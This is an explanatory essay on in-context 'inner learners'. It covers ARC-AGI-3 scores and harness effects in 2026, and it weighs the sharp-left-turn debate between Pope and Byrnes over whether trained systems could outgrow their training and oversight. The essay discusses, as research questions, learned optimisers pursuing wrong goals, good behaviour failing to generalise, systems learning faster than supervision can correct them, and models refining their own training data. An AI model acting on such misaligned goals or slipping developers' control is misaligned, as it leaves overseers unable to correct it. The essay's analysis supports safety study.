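The best model scored 0.50% at the March release, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. For comparison, finishing only the first level of every five-level game at human efficiency would earn 6.7%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The December scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on results the foundation released on 4 December.

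| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. For example, ARC Prize only had time to test Opus 5 at its "high" reasoning setting, whereas Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum setting.

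The rise seems to come mostly from models working out more of the games, rather than playing the same games more efficiently, so experience now helps them on a wider range of tasks. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve games eventually but waste many actions on the way. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

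### The same model in two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It sends the model each new frame, passes on the chosen action, and determines how much of the game history remains available to the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. Astra's features carry its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and use compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

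OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much this could matter. It examined why an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the private games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 frames. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end.

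When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. The company estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. The 38.3% reflects both changes, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

ARC Prize's results for Astra cover six reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before acting.

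| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

From the low reasoning setting upwards, more thinking helped a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other. A plausible explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again on every move, so thinking longer partly makes up for poor memory. It is unclear why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. If the no-reasoning setting really turns off hidden reasoning, Astra had none to carry over, and compaction probably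 accounts for much of the difference.

This comparison is the closest the ARC-AGI-3 results come to a controlled experiment, because the weights are the same in both columns. More computation does not explain the extra points, since Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses. The inner learner's performance thus depended heavily on what the surrounding software let it retain, which fits the evidence from Kirsch and colleagues and from AdA that the amount of stored state matters. A model can look like a poor learner largely because it keeps losing information it has already gathered.

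Besides losing information, the Standard harness may lower scores by putting OpenAI's models in an unfamiliar situation, since they are trained with their reasoning retained. AdA similarly did poorly on long episodes until it had trained on them. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future general intelligence should manage with it. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, while the adapter better shows what a particular model can learn when its memory works as intended. However, scores with the adapter are so close to 100% that the test can no longer show further improvement.

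Better memory handling does not help if the model cannot work out the rules. The foundation's paper describes a harness from Duke University that let Claude Opus 4.6 search its own history by writing code. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on a variant of another. The foundation's conclusion that specially built harnesses do not carry over to new games seems too strong, because the researchers developed their harnesses on three other games and the score still rose on one of these two.

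### What could explain the rise

Context management by the providers cannot fully explain the rise between March and December, because scores also rose sharply in the Standard harness. This assumes that ARC Prize kept the official harness much the same throughout. The Decoder, a technology news site, also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize treated companies unequally by testing OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. Even so, unequal treatment could not easily explain a rise from 0.50% to 81.2% between two Anthropic models.

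A model can also get better at managing its memory by writing better notes. Astra developed a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned to make. ARC Prize considered its notes unusually precise and dense. This skill is stored in the weights, so it remains a possible explanation even when the harness is held fixed. It may also be a large part of learning in context for a model that has to choose what to remember.

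Larger model size is another possible cause of the commercial models' gains, but ARC Prize's results do not include parameter counts. The foundation's public competition shows that progress does not require a very large model. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first mid-year prize to Tufa Labs for a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. The same team won the final competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and all the winning systems can run offline. However, the teams built these systems for ARC-AGI-3, and the competition used a separate set of private games, so their scores are not directly comparable with Astra's.

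ORBIT's results make reinforcement learning a plausible cause also, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which describes how the model played but not what in its training produced the improvement.

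Training on similar games is the hardest explanation to assess. The private games make it unlikely that models memorised solutions, although the foundation admits a small risk of leaks because it tests commercial models through outside companies' servers. A developer could still generate thousands of lookalike games and train on them. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model whose reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours although nobody had mentioned the benchmark or its colours. The foundation calls such training "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to discount it for ARC-AGI-3, but cannot inspect the companies' training data.

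If developers trained models on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3's, the benchmark would be a weaker measure of general intelligence. It might still be equally good evidence about in-context adaptation, because AdA's test tasks also resembled its training tasks. The scores would suggest that training on a wide pool of tasks can produce a very capable inner learner for this kind of game, but they would be much weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks of other kinds.

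Models may also face simpler obstacles. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. A model that has trouble seeing shapes in a long list of numbers might fail before it learns any rules. The foundation disagrees, because the Duke harness solved some games using the same text format. Astra's results also count against perception as the main obstacle for that model, since the adapter changed what it remembered and raised its score to almost 100%. It is still unclear whether perception is the main obstacle for weaker models.

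The public evidence therefore shows that better harnesses alone did not produce the rise, and that a model does not have to be very large to do well. It is not enough to separate the effects of model size, reinforcement learning and training on similar games, several of which probably contributed.

### In-context learning compared with fine-tuning

Smaller open models allow more controlled comparisons. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, taught the same model the same task in context and by fine-tuning.

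Each example was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 with one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted as points, a straight line separates the two labels, and the model has to work out where the line is. The team could change the task by rotating the line. At 45 degrees, for instance, the label depends on which number is larger. Both methods received the same examples in the same order, up to 200 for each label, and the team then tested the model on all 10,000 possible pairs.

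With Llama3-8B, the main model, in-context learning and fine-tuning progressed at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy. This adds to the evidence from Kirsch and colleagues that learning in context can keep up with gradient descent when examples are limited. The comparison is fairer in one respect, because fine-tuning also started from the pretrained model rather than from scratch. But the task is very small, and fine-tuning can use far more than 400 examples.

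In-context learning and fine-tuning made different mistakes. In-context learning worked best when the line was horizontal, vertical or at 45 degrees. At other angles, the model tended to shift the line towards the diagonal, as if it were labelling pairs by which number was larger. After only a few examples, it also tended to give a pair the same label as an earlier pair that shared one of its numbers. Fine-tuning also did better at those angles, but its bias towards the diagonal was weaker. Confavreux and colleagues think that in-context learning relies more heavily on habits from pretraining, as one would expect if the inner learner starts with a strong prior.

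The order of the examples could also mislead the in-context learner. When the two labels strictly alternated, the model continued the pattern and gave every new pair the same label, whatever its numbers. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. The alternation was evidence about the next label but irrelevant to the task. An inner learner can thus fail by learning the wrong thing from its context, even when the context contains enough information to solve the problem.

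Fine-tuning made the network's activations cluster by label, while in-context learning preserved more detail about each pair. This difference might help explain why some earlier studies found that in-context learning generalised better from few examples. However, other studies found the opposite, and the team did not test whether the clustering caused any difference in behaviour.

Larger and newer models did not consistently learn better in context. When the team repeated parts of the experiment with models of up to 27 billion parameters, several newer and larger ones needed more examples than Llama3-8B or were less accurate. The models came from different families with different pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

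### What longer contexts add and take away

Some claims about the benefits of longer contexts are not based on new experiments. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) proposes investment in context as a third way to improve AI, alongside more training and more thinking time. It is a position paper with no new model or controlled experiment, so its prediction that this investment will help at practical model sizes still needs to be tested.

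The measurements that Qiu collects from other researchers are more informative but limited. Shao and colleagues found steady gains as a model gained access to a larger store of documents, and a small model with documents sometimes beat a larger one without them. That result concerns looking up information rather than learning from experience. Montgomery and colleagues fitted performance on three tasks with a formula that multiplies two curves that level off, one for training compute and one for prompt length. A separate penalty applies when the prompt exceeds the model's context window.

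That formula implies that, within the window, a longer prompt multiplies performance by the same factor for every model. For example, if doubling the prompt raises a weak model's score from 0.20 to 0.30, it raises a stronger model's from 0.40 to 0.60. Both scores rise by half, although the stronger model gains more points. This differs from AdA, where larger models removed a larger share of their shortfall. The formula also implies that the benefit of longer prompts levels off at a length that depends on the task.

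Training on longer contexts can also hurt performance. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained language models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of long books. They varied only the context window, the amount of text the model could process at once. Scores on language understanding and factual questions rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell. The models predicted ordinary text best with a window of about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same at all four sizes, even though models with longer windows used more computation in training.

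These tests gave the models no extra context, so the decline mainly shows a loss of in-weights learning and is not evidence that models trained on long contexts are worse at using them. The team attributes the decline to substitution, in which a model is less likely to store an answer in its weights if the context usually contains it during training. They also prove that the minimum information a model must store to reach a given accuracy never rises as its context grows, because a model can always ignore the extra text. The proof shows that this substitution is possible but does not establish that training will produce it.

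In a second experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and either none, four or all eight were about the right subject. Models that had trained with more relevant documents did better when a test question came with helpful ones. But they did worse with no documents, and they more often gave a wrong answer when the documents supported it. These results held across model sizes.

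This substitution is the reverse of what Singh and colleagues observed, where recall from the weights gradually replaced the use of context. Which one replaces the other seems to depend on which is easier to learn. In a further experiment with very small networks, Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the number of worked examples in the context on four artificial tasks. As the number grew, reliance on the examples rose steadily for simple operations on bits and strings, but not for arithmetic, and for a letter-shifting cipher it changed only at the longest context. A long context in training therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn from it, and a model that does use its context may rely on it too much.

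## What the trends mean for the claim that inner learners stay weak

In several kinds of experiments, in-context adaptation improved with larger networks, longer memory or more varied training tasks. If these trends continue, trained networks will contain increasingly capable inner learners. Some AI safety researchers fear that such a learner could outgrow the training that shaped it, while others expect it to remain a minor part of the system.

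### Evolution and the "sharp left turn"

The fear rests partly on an analogy in which evolution corresponds to outer training and learning within a lifetime corresponds to the inner learner. Evolution changes genes slowly, but the brains it produced learn within a lifetime, and human abilities have grown far faster than genes could change. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicted a similar "sharp left turn" for AI. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes his guess that some system will begin to generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that its good behaviour will not generalise with it.

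Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humans progressed so quickly because culture let them pass on what they learned, not because the brain suddenly became a much better learner. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step that evolution takes. In other animals, the results are lost when the generation dies, but human culture preserves some of them. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

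Pope argues that AI development has no comparable reserve, because developers put most of their computation into one large training run rather than millions of short-lived learners. To repeat the human case, they would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope considers this a terrible plan even for someone who cares only about capability. As evidence, he cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which was proposed with 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

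This conclusion is narrower than the claim that inner learners stay weak. Pope argues against a sudden jump caused by a huge hidden imbalance between two learning processes. An inner learner that gradually became strong as training improved would not contradict his argument. He also accepts that AI could advance very quickly in other ways, for example if AI systems contributed to AI research or gathered new data for their own training.

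Pope seems to go too far in holding that evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI if we understand why humans took off and the cause is absent from AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope's rule is reasonable when we know that the cause is absent. Whether AI training lacks it is a harder question, and experiments on inner learners give some evidence about that.

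### The opposing case

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it. He prefers an invented story about a designer called Ev, who creates the human brain 100,000 years ago. She gives it a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, tests people in Africa and then leaves them alone. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games, contraception and drugs that suppress the hunger she installed. Nobody has redesigned the brain since. People learned, used what they had learned to change their surroundings, and so created situations Ev never tested.

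In this version, learning within a lifetime corresponds to AI training, and the surprises come from what the finished system later discovers. Byrnes thinks open-ended discovery requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. He thinks Pope explains how ideas pass between people but leaves out selection and accumulation.

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that publicly available models did not combine all three to any significant degree. One reason he gave is that a model in use can accumulate knowledge only within its context window, which he considers far more limited than changing the weights. This puts him closer to the optimists than one might expect. He is concerned about a future system that keeps learning without limit, by whatever mechanism. In replies to readers, he describes such learning as a kind of progress separate from scaling. Whether adaptation improves with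 model size or memory length would therefore not settle whether his concern is justified.

In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect outer training to produce strong general learners with the wrong aims. Training corrects a wrong belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but a wrong goal may fit the training objective in every case that training covers, in which case training won't correct it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) separates the question of when a trained network will itself be an optimiser from the similar question of what its objective will then be.

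The claim that inner learners stay weak therefore mixes several statements that need different evidence:

1. An inner learner does far less optimisation than the training that produced it.
2. It cannot gain abilities that training did not prepare.
3. What it learns disappears when the context ends.
4. Even a strong inner learner need not have goals of its own.

### How much of the optimisation happens inside

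Judged by the number of steps, the optimists are clearly right. The main single-player version of DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) trained for 100 billion steps, while thirteen trials on a new task last at most 3,900. Outer training therefore had at least 25.6 million steps for each one that the inner learner gets.

The inner learner nevertheless did well. In the size experiment, at most 3,600 further steps of experience raised the largest agent's median score from about 0.65 on one trial to about 0.95 on the thirteenth, where 1 is the fine-tuned agent's best. (The largest agent had trained for 75 billion steps, which makes the ratio about 19 million to one.)

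A small share of the steps can have a large effect because outer training and the inner learner solve different problems. Outer training has to learn, once for all tasks, how to see, move and carry objects, what kinds of hidden rule exist, and how to test for them. The inner learner has to learn only what is specific to the current task.

A rough calculation shows how little information that can be. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* puts the number of possible tasks at more than 10⁴⁰. If 10⁴⁰ tasks were equally likely, picking out one of them would take

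$$\log_2 10^{40}\approx 133\ \text{bits},$$

or about 0.03 bits per step over 3,900 steps. The agent also receives part of this information for free, because it can read the goal and see its surroundings. The calculation leaves out the effort of finding the information, which can be much greater, as it is for a player looking for the one lever in a thousand that pays.

The ratio also depends on what one counts. The second row of the table uses an illustrative figure of 100,000 steps of experience per weight update.

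| What is counted | Outer process | Thirteen trials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of experience in all training | 100 billion | 3,900 | 25.6 million |
| Updates, to the weights or to the memory | 1 million | 3,900 | about 260 |
| Steps of fine-tuning per test task | under 500,000 | 3,900 | under 130 |

The last row is most relevant to how quickly each process learns something new, because both start from an agent that has already had most of its training. Fine-tuning used up to 130 times as much experience per task and ended with a somewhat higher score. But it continued until the agent stopped improving, so we can't tell how soon it matched the score from the thirteenth trial. The in-context image classifiers of Kirsch and colleagues beat gradient descent when both had only 99 examples.

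Outer training produced all of these abilities in the inner learner, much as evolution produced the human ability to learn. This origin does not limit what the finished system can do.

Inner steps may also be more useful than outer ones, because a learner that acts can choose what to look at next. In the discussion under Pope's essay, one commenter compares two ways to spend a week looking for a good AI experiment. You could read randomly chosen papers at exactly one second per word, or you could follow promising leads, reread confusing parts and stop to think. The second is obviously better for a person. Another commenter agrees but doubts that it is the best use of computation for current AI systems, for which predicting huge amounts of text has been more efficient. The AdA results do not settle this, since the Adaptive Agents Team found no sign that AdA gave up reward on the first trial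 to explore for later ones.

Pope suggests testing for an inner learner like the brain by looking for a part of the system that updates about a billion times more often than the outer optimiser. AdA's memory changes at every step, but a training episode lasted at most 1,800 steps, about 700,000 times fewer than the updates in Pope's human generation. *ReLIC* has the longest memory among the simulated agents, but its 64,000 steps are still about 20,000 times too few. Longer memories are narrowing this gap, but nobody has trained an agent of this kind on anywhere near a human lifetime of experience.

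### Abilities that training did not prepare

The evidence contradicts the claim that an inner learner can adapt only to tasks that were in its training. AdA adapted to new combinations of goals and rules, and the transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues solved regression tasks that a Bayesian learner using the training distribution as its prior would have got wrong. The evidence is much more favourable to the weaker claim that training must have included tasks of a similar kind.

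People who claim that inner learners stay weak can point out that AdA failed to use tools, Vintix II struggled with unfamiliar robot tasks when it had no demonstrations, and Kwon and colleagues' transformers made errors on tasks outside the directions covered in training.

The number of trials is a similar limit, since AdA kept improving beyond 13 trials only after training on longer episodes. The optimists can reasonably conclude that outer training determines how far an inner learner can improve and which tasks it can learn.

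But the same result shows that these limits can change, and training on a wider range of tasks likewise let other networks adapt to more tasks. Some learners have also adapted to tasks well outside their training. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer, trained on handwritten digits, adapted to images of clothing, and ORBIT's language model, trained on five games, adapted to two new ones. Leading models also improved steeply on ARC-AGI-3, although their developers may have trained them on similar games.

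A developer can prepare an ability without foreseeing it in detail. Training on thousands of hidden rules can teach a general way of finding them, which also works on rules nobody thought of. The statement therefore becomes less reassuring as training becomes more varied. It is still somewhat reassuring, because an agent trained only in simulated worlds has no obvious way to learn chemistry.

Pope draws a more hopeful lesson from the same dependence on training. He thinks humans became so versatile because science and culture kept widening what people could learn from, not because of a small change to the brain. He therefore sees no reason to expect sudden jumps in generality unless the training data widens too. The evidence from agents mostly fits this view, since agents with broader training repeatedly adapted more broadly.

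It is less certain that the change will be gradual. Pope argues that improvements to individual brains had smooth effects, and AdA's scores rose fairly smoothly with size. In the small image experiments, however, runs with about 6,000 tasks mostly either memorised or generalised. One commenter under Pope's essay expects advanced AI to reach a similar threshold, where a system becomes good enough at choosing what to learn that each gain helps it make the next. The image experiments show that learning to learn can appear abruptly during outer training, but they used simple networks and tasks, so they are weak evidence that a large general system would change as suddenly.

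Nearly all the evidence for strong inner learners also has a gap concerning selection, Byrnes's second ingredient. Almost all of these learners received outside feedback on whether they were right, in the form of rewards, game results or labelled examples. In much of science, law and business, such feedback is not quickly available.

Byrnes and Pope disagree about how much this matters. Pope argues that a system can teach itself whenever it judges outputs better than it produces them, since it can generate many attempts and train on the best. He expects it would still need new data to master a new field. Byrnes replies that people also improve their judgement without outside verdicts, as mathematicians did long before computers could check proofs, and that deciding which data are worth collecting takes good judgement. The experiments on in-context adaptation cannot settle the disagreement,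 because they show that networks can learn quickly from reliable feedback but reveal very little about how networks learn without it.

### What remains after the context ends

AdA's memory resets between episodes, so even a very good inner learner of this kind starts every task from the same point. This loss of learning matters more to Pope's argument than the number of steps, because he attributes the human take-off to the moment when learning stopped disappearing with each generation.

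Language models in use are more like Pope's animals in this respect than his comparison with training runs suggests. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and users then run a trillion tokens through it every day. After ten days, the model has processed as much text in use as in training. Whatever it worked out in use is spread over millions of separate contexts and is lost unless someone stores it.

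The simplest way to store what a model learns in context is to write it down. Suppose a model working on a company's software spends an hour discovering that the tests fail unless a certain database is running. Before the context ends, it notes this in a file. The next day, the software that runs the model puts the file into a fresh context, and the model starts the database before running the tests. The discovery carries over even though the weights have not changed. Other copies of the model can also use the file, a little like people sharing knowledge through culture.

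Some evidence suggests that text can carry much of what an inner learner has learned. LaMer's model did better with only its written reflections than with the full record, and GPT-6 Astra did fairly well on ARC-AGI-3 with only its notes, though far better when it kept more. AdA's gains from demonstrations show that experience can also pass from one agent to another.

Each of these tests covers a single task or game, so they do not show that notes from a thousand tasks would make a model steadily more capable. Every note the model reads takes up room in the context, and the model must find the right one among many. It must also recognise and delete notes that turn out to be wrong. A long history can even do harm, as it did to the navigation agent trained only on short ones.

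Some knowledge may not fit into notes. A commenter under Pope's essay believes that learning in the weights can do things that learning in the context cannot. The commenter's comparison is a student who could not gain a deep understanding of chemistry in ten minutes, whatever anyone showed them. Similarly, reading a description of how to ride a bicycle doesn't give someone the skill of riding. A model with fixed weights can act on a note only if it already has the skills to use it.

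Another commenter answers that developers can usually move gains from the context into the weights by distillation. For example, they might record a model solving a problem on its third attempt, then train it to produce that solution on its first. The next version starts where the last one finished and can use its context to learn something harder. The commenter thinks learning how to learn may be an exception. AdA also benefited from distillation, but its teacher and students both learned through outer training, so the result does not show that gains made within a context accumulate over many rounds.

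Distillation brings back outer training, which lets developers inspect what they are adding. Pope thinks AI could advance very quickly by two routes, and distillation resembles the one in which AI systems keep refining their own training data. He considers this the riskier of the two because data shape a model's values more than its architecture does, but he still thinks the risks are manageable.

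Persistent memory thus weakens the claim that inner learning disappears, but does not by itself recreate the imbalance seen in humans. In the example above, keeping everything from ten days of use would double the model's experience. Keeping everything from a year would multiply it by about 37, far below Pope's factor of 100,000 for culture, and much of that experience would be repetitive. The factor of 37 could also be too low, if an inner learner learns more from each step than gradient descent does. On these rough numbers, Pope has good reason to doubt a sudden jump like the human one, but there is little reason to expect inner learners to stay weak.

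### Whether outer training can keep control

Optimists also argue that developers can watch what a system learns, change the reward or the data, and train it again, whereas evolution had no way to correct a person who learned something that reduced their number of children. This argument does not depend on the inner learner being weak.

The experiments confirm that outer training strongly influences inner learning. Changes to the reward or the training data altered how well LaMer's models did across attempts, whether in-context learning persisted in Singh and colleagues' network, and how heavily Uzunoglu and colleagues' models relied on their context. A developer who wanted an inner learner to explore less, or to stop sooner, could try several approaches.

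This kind of influence does not give developers reliable control, because they can also shape an inner learner by accident. For instance, AdA's discount may have discouraged exploration that could have raised its last-trial scores. Ortega and colleagues argue that a network can even learn to learn when nobody intended it to.

Another difficulty is that outer training corrects behaviour only after it has occurred, and only if someone or something has scored it as bad. Between weight updates, a system with a long context can learn a great deal, and a system with persistent notes can pass on what it learned. Supervision during use can fill some of this gap. Byrnes considers this an important difference from Ev, who stayed away for 100,000 years, but he doubts that people will keep up with every step once AI systems can make discoveries by themselves.

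### Why the scores do not reveal goals

The experiments on in-context adaptation all measure how much reward an inner learner receives or how many answers it gets right. None measures its aims, and systems with very different aims can get the same score.

AdA receives both a description of the goal and its last reward, so an agent like it could do well for different reasons. Suppose the goal is to hold a black cube. One agent might try to do what the description says. Another might ignore the description where it can and repeat whatever raised the reward earlier in the episode. A third might tend to combine objects because doing so usually led to reward in training. In XLand, the agent gets reward only when it meets the described goal, so the first two agents could behave identically on every test task. The third would often do well too.

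Singh and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem, because copying and recall both gave the right answer until the team swapped the labels. None of the adaptation experiments above set up a similar conflict between possible goals.

Wang and colleagues' bandit network failed when its inputs did not include the reward, but this does not answer the question either. The network needed the reward as information about which arm was better, and a system can use a signal as information without pursuing it for its own sake.

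The idea of wanting something may not even apply to some inner learners. The simple bandit player that keeps a running count learns which arm is better, but it has no aim beyond its rule for choosing an arm. A regression transformer may reduce its error with each layer without planning anything. These systems show that a system can learn without having goals of its own. AdA goes further, because it can pursue a different goal in each task when the environment supplies one. This supports the optimists' claim that a strong inner learner need not have goals of its own, though a system that learns in more open-ended surroundings might be different.

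The theory also doesn't determine a network's internal objective. On the training distribution, a Bayes-optimal agent acts as if it wanted to maximise the training reward, but many internal objectives could produce the same behaviour there and different behaviour elsewhere. We can't infer which of them a network has from the fact that it adapts better.

Optimists also argue that good goals will carry over to new situations because, as Byrnes summarises it, knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one, so an AI system could learn human preferences about things far beyond its abilities. Byrnes asks whether those preferences would survive after the system had repeatedly changed its own ideas and options. The adaptation experiments provide no evidence on this either, because the designers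 fixed the goal and the scoring before each test began.

Even if stronger inner learners never developed goals of their own, they would still matter for safety, because the better a system learns during a task, the less its initial abilities predict what it can do later. A safety test that allowed AdA only one attempt would have missed most of what it could do on its harder test tasks. Similarly, if a language model can keep notes, a test that starts with an empty notebook may not show what the model could do after months of use.
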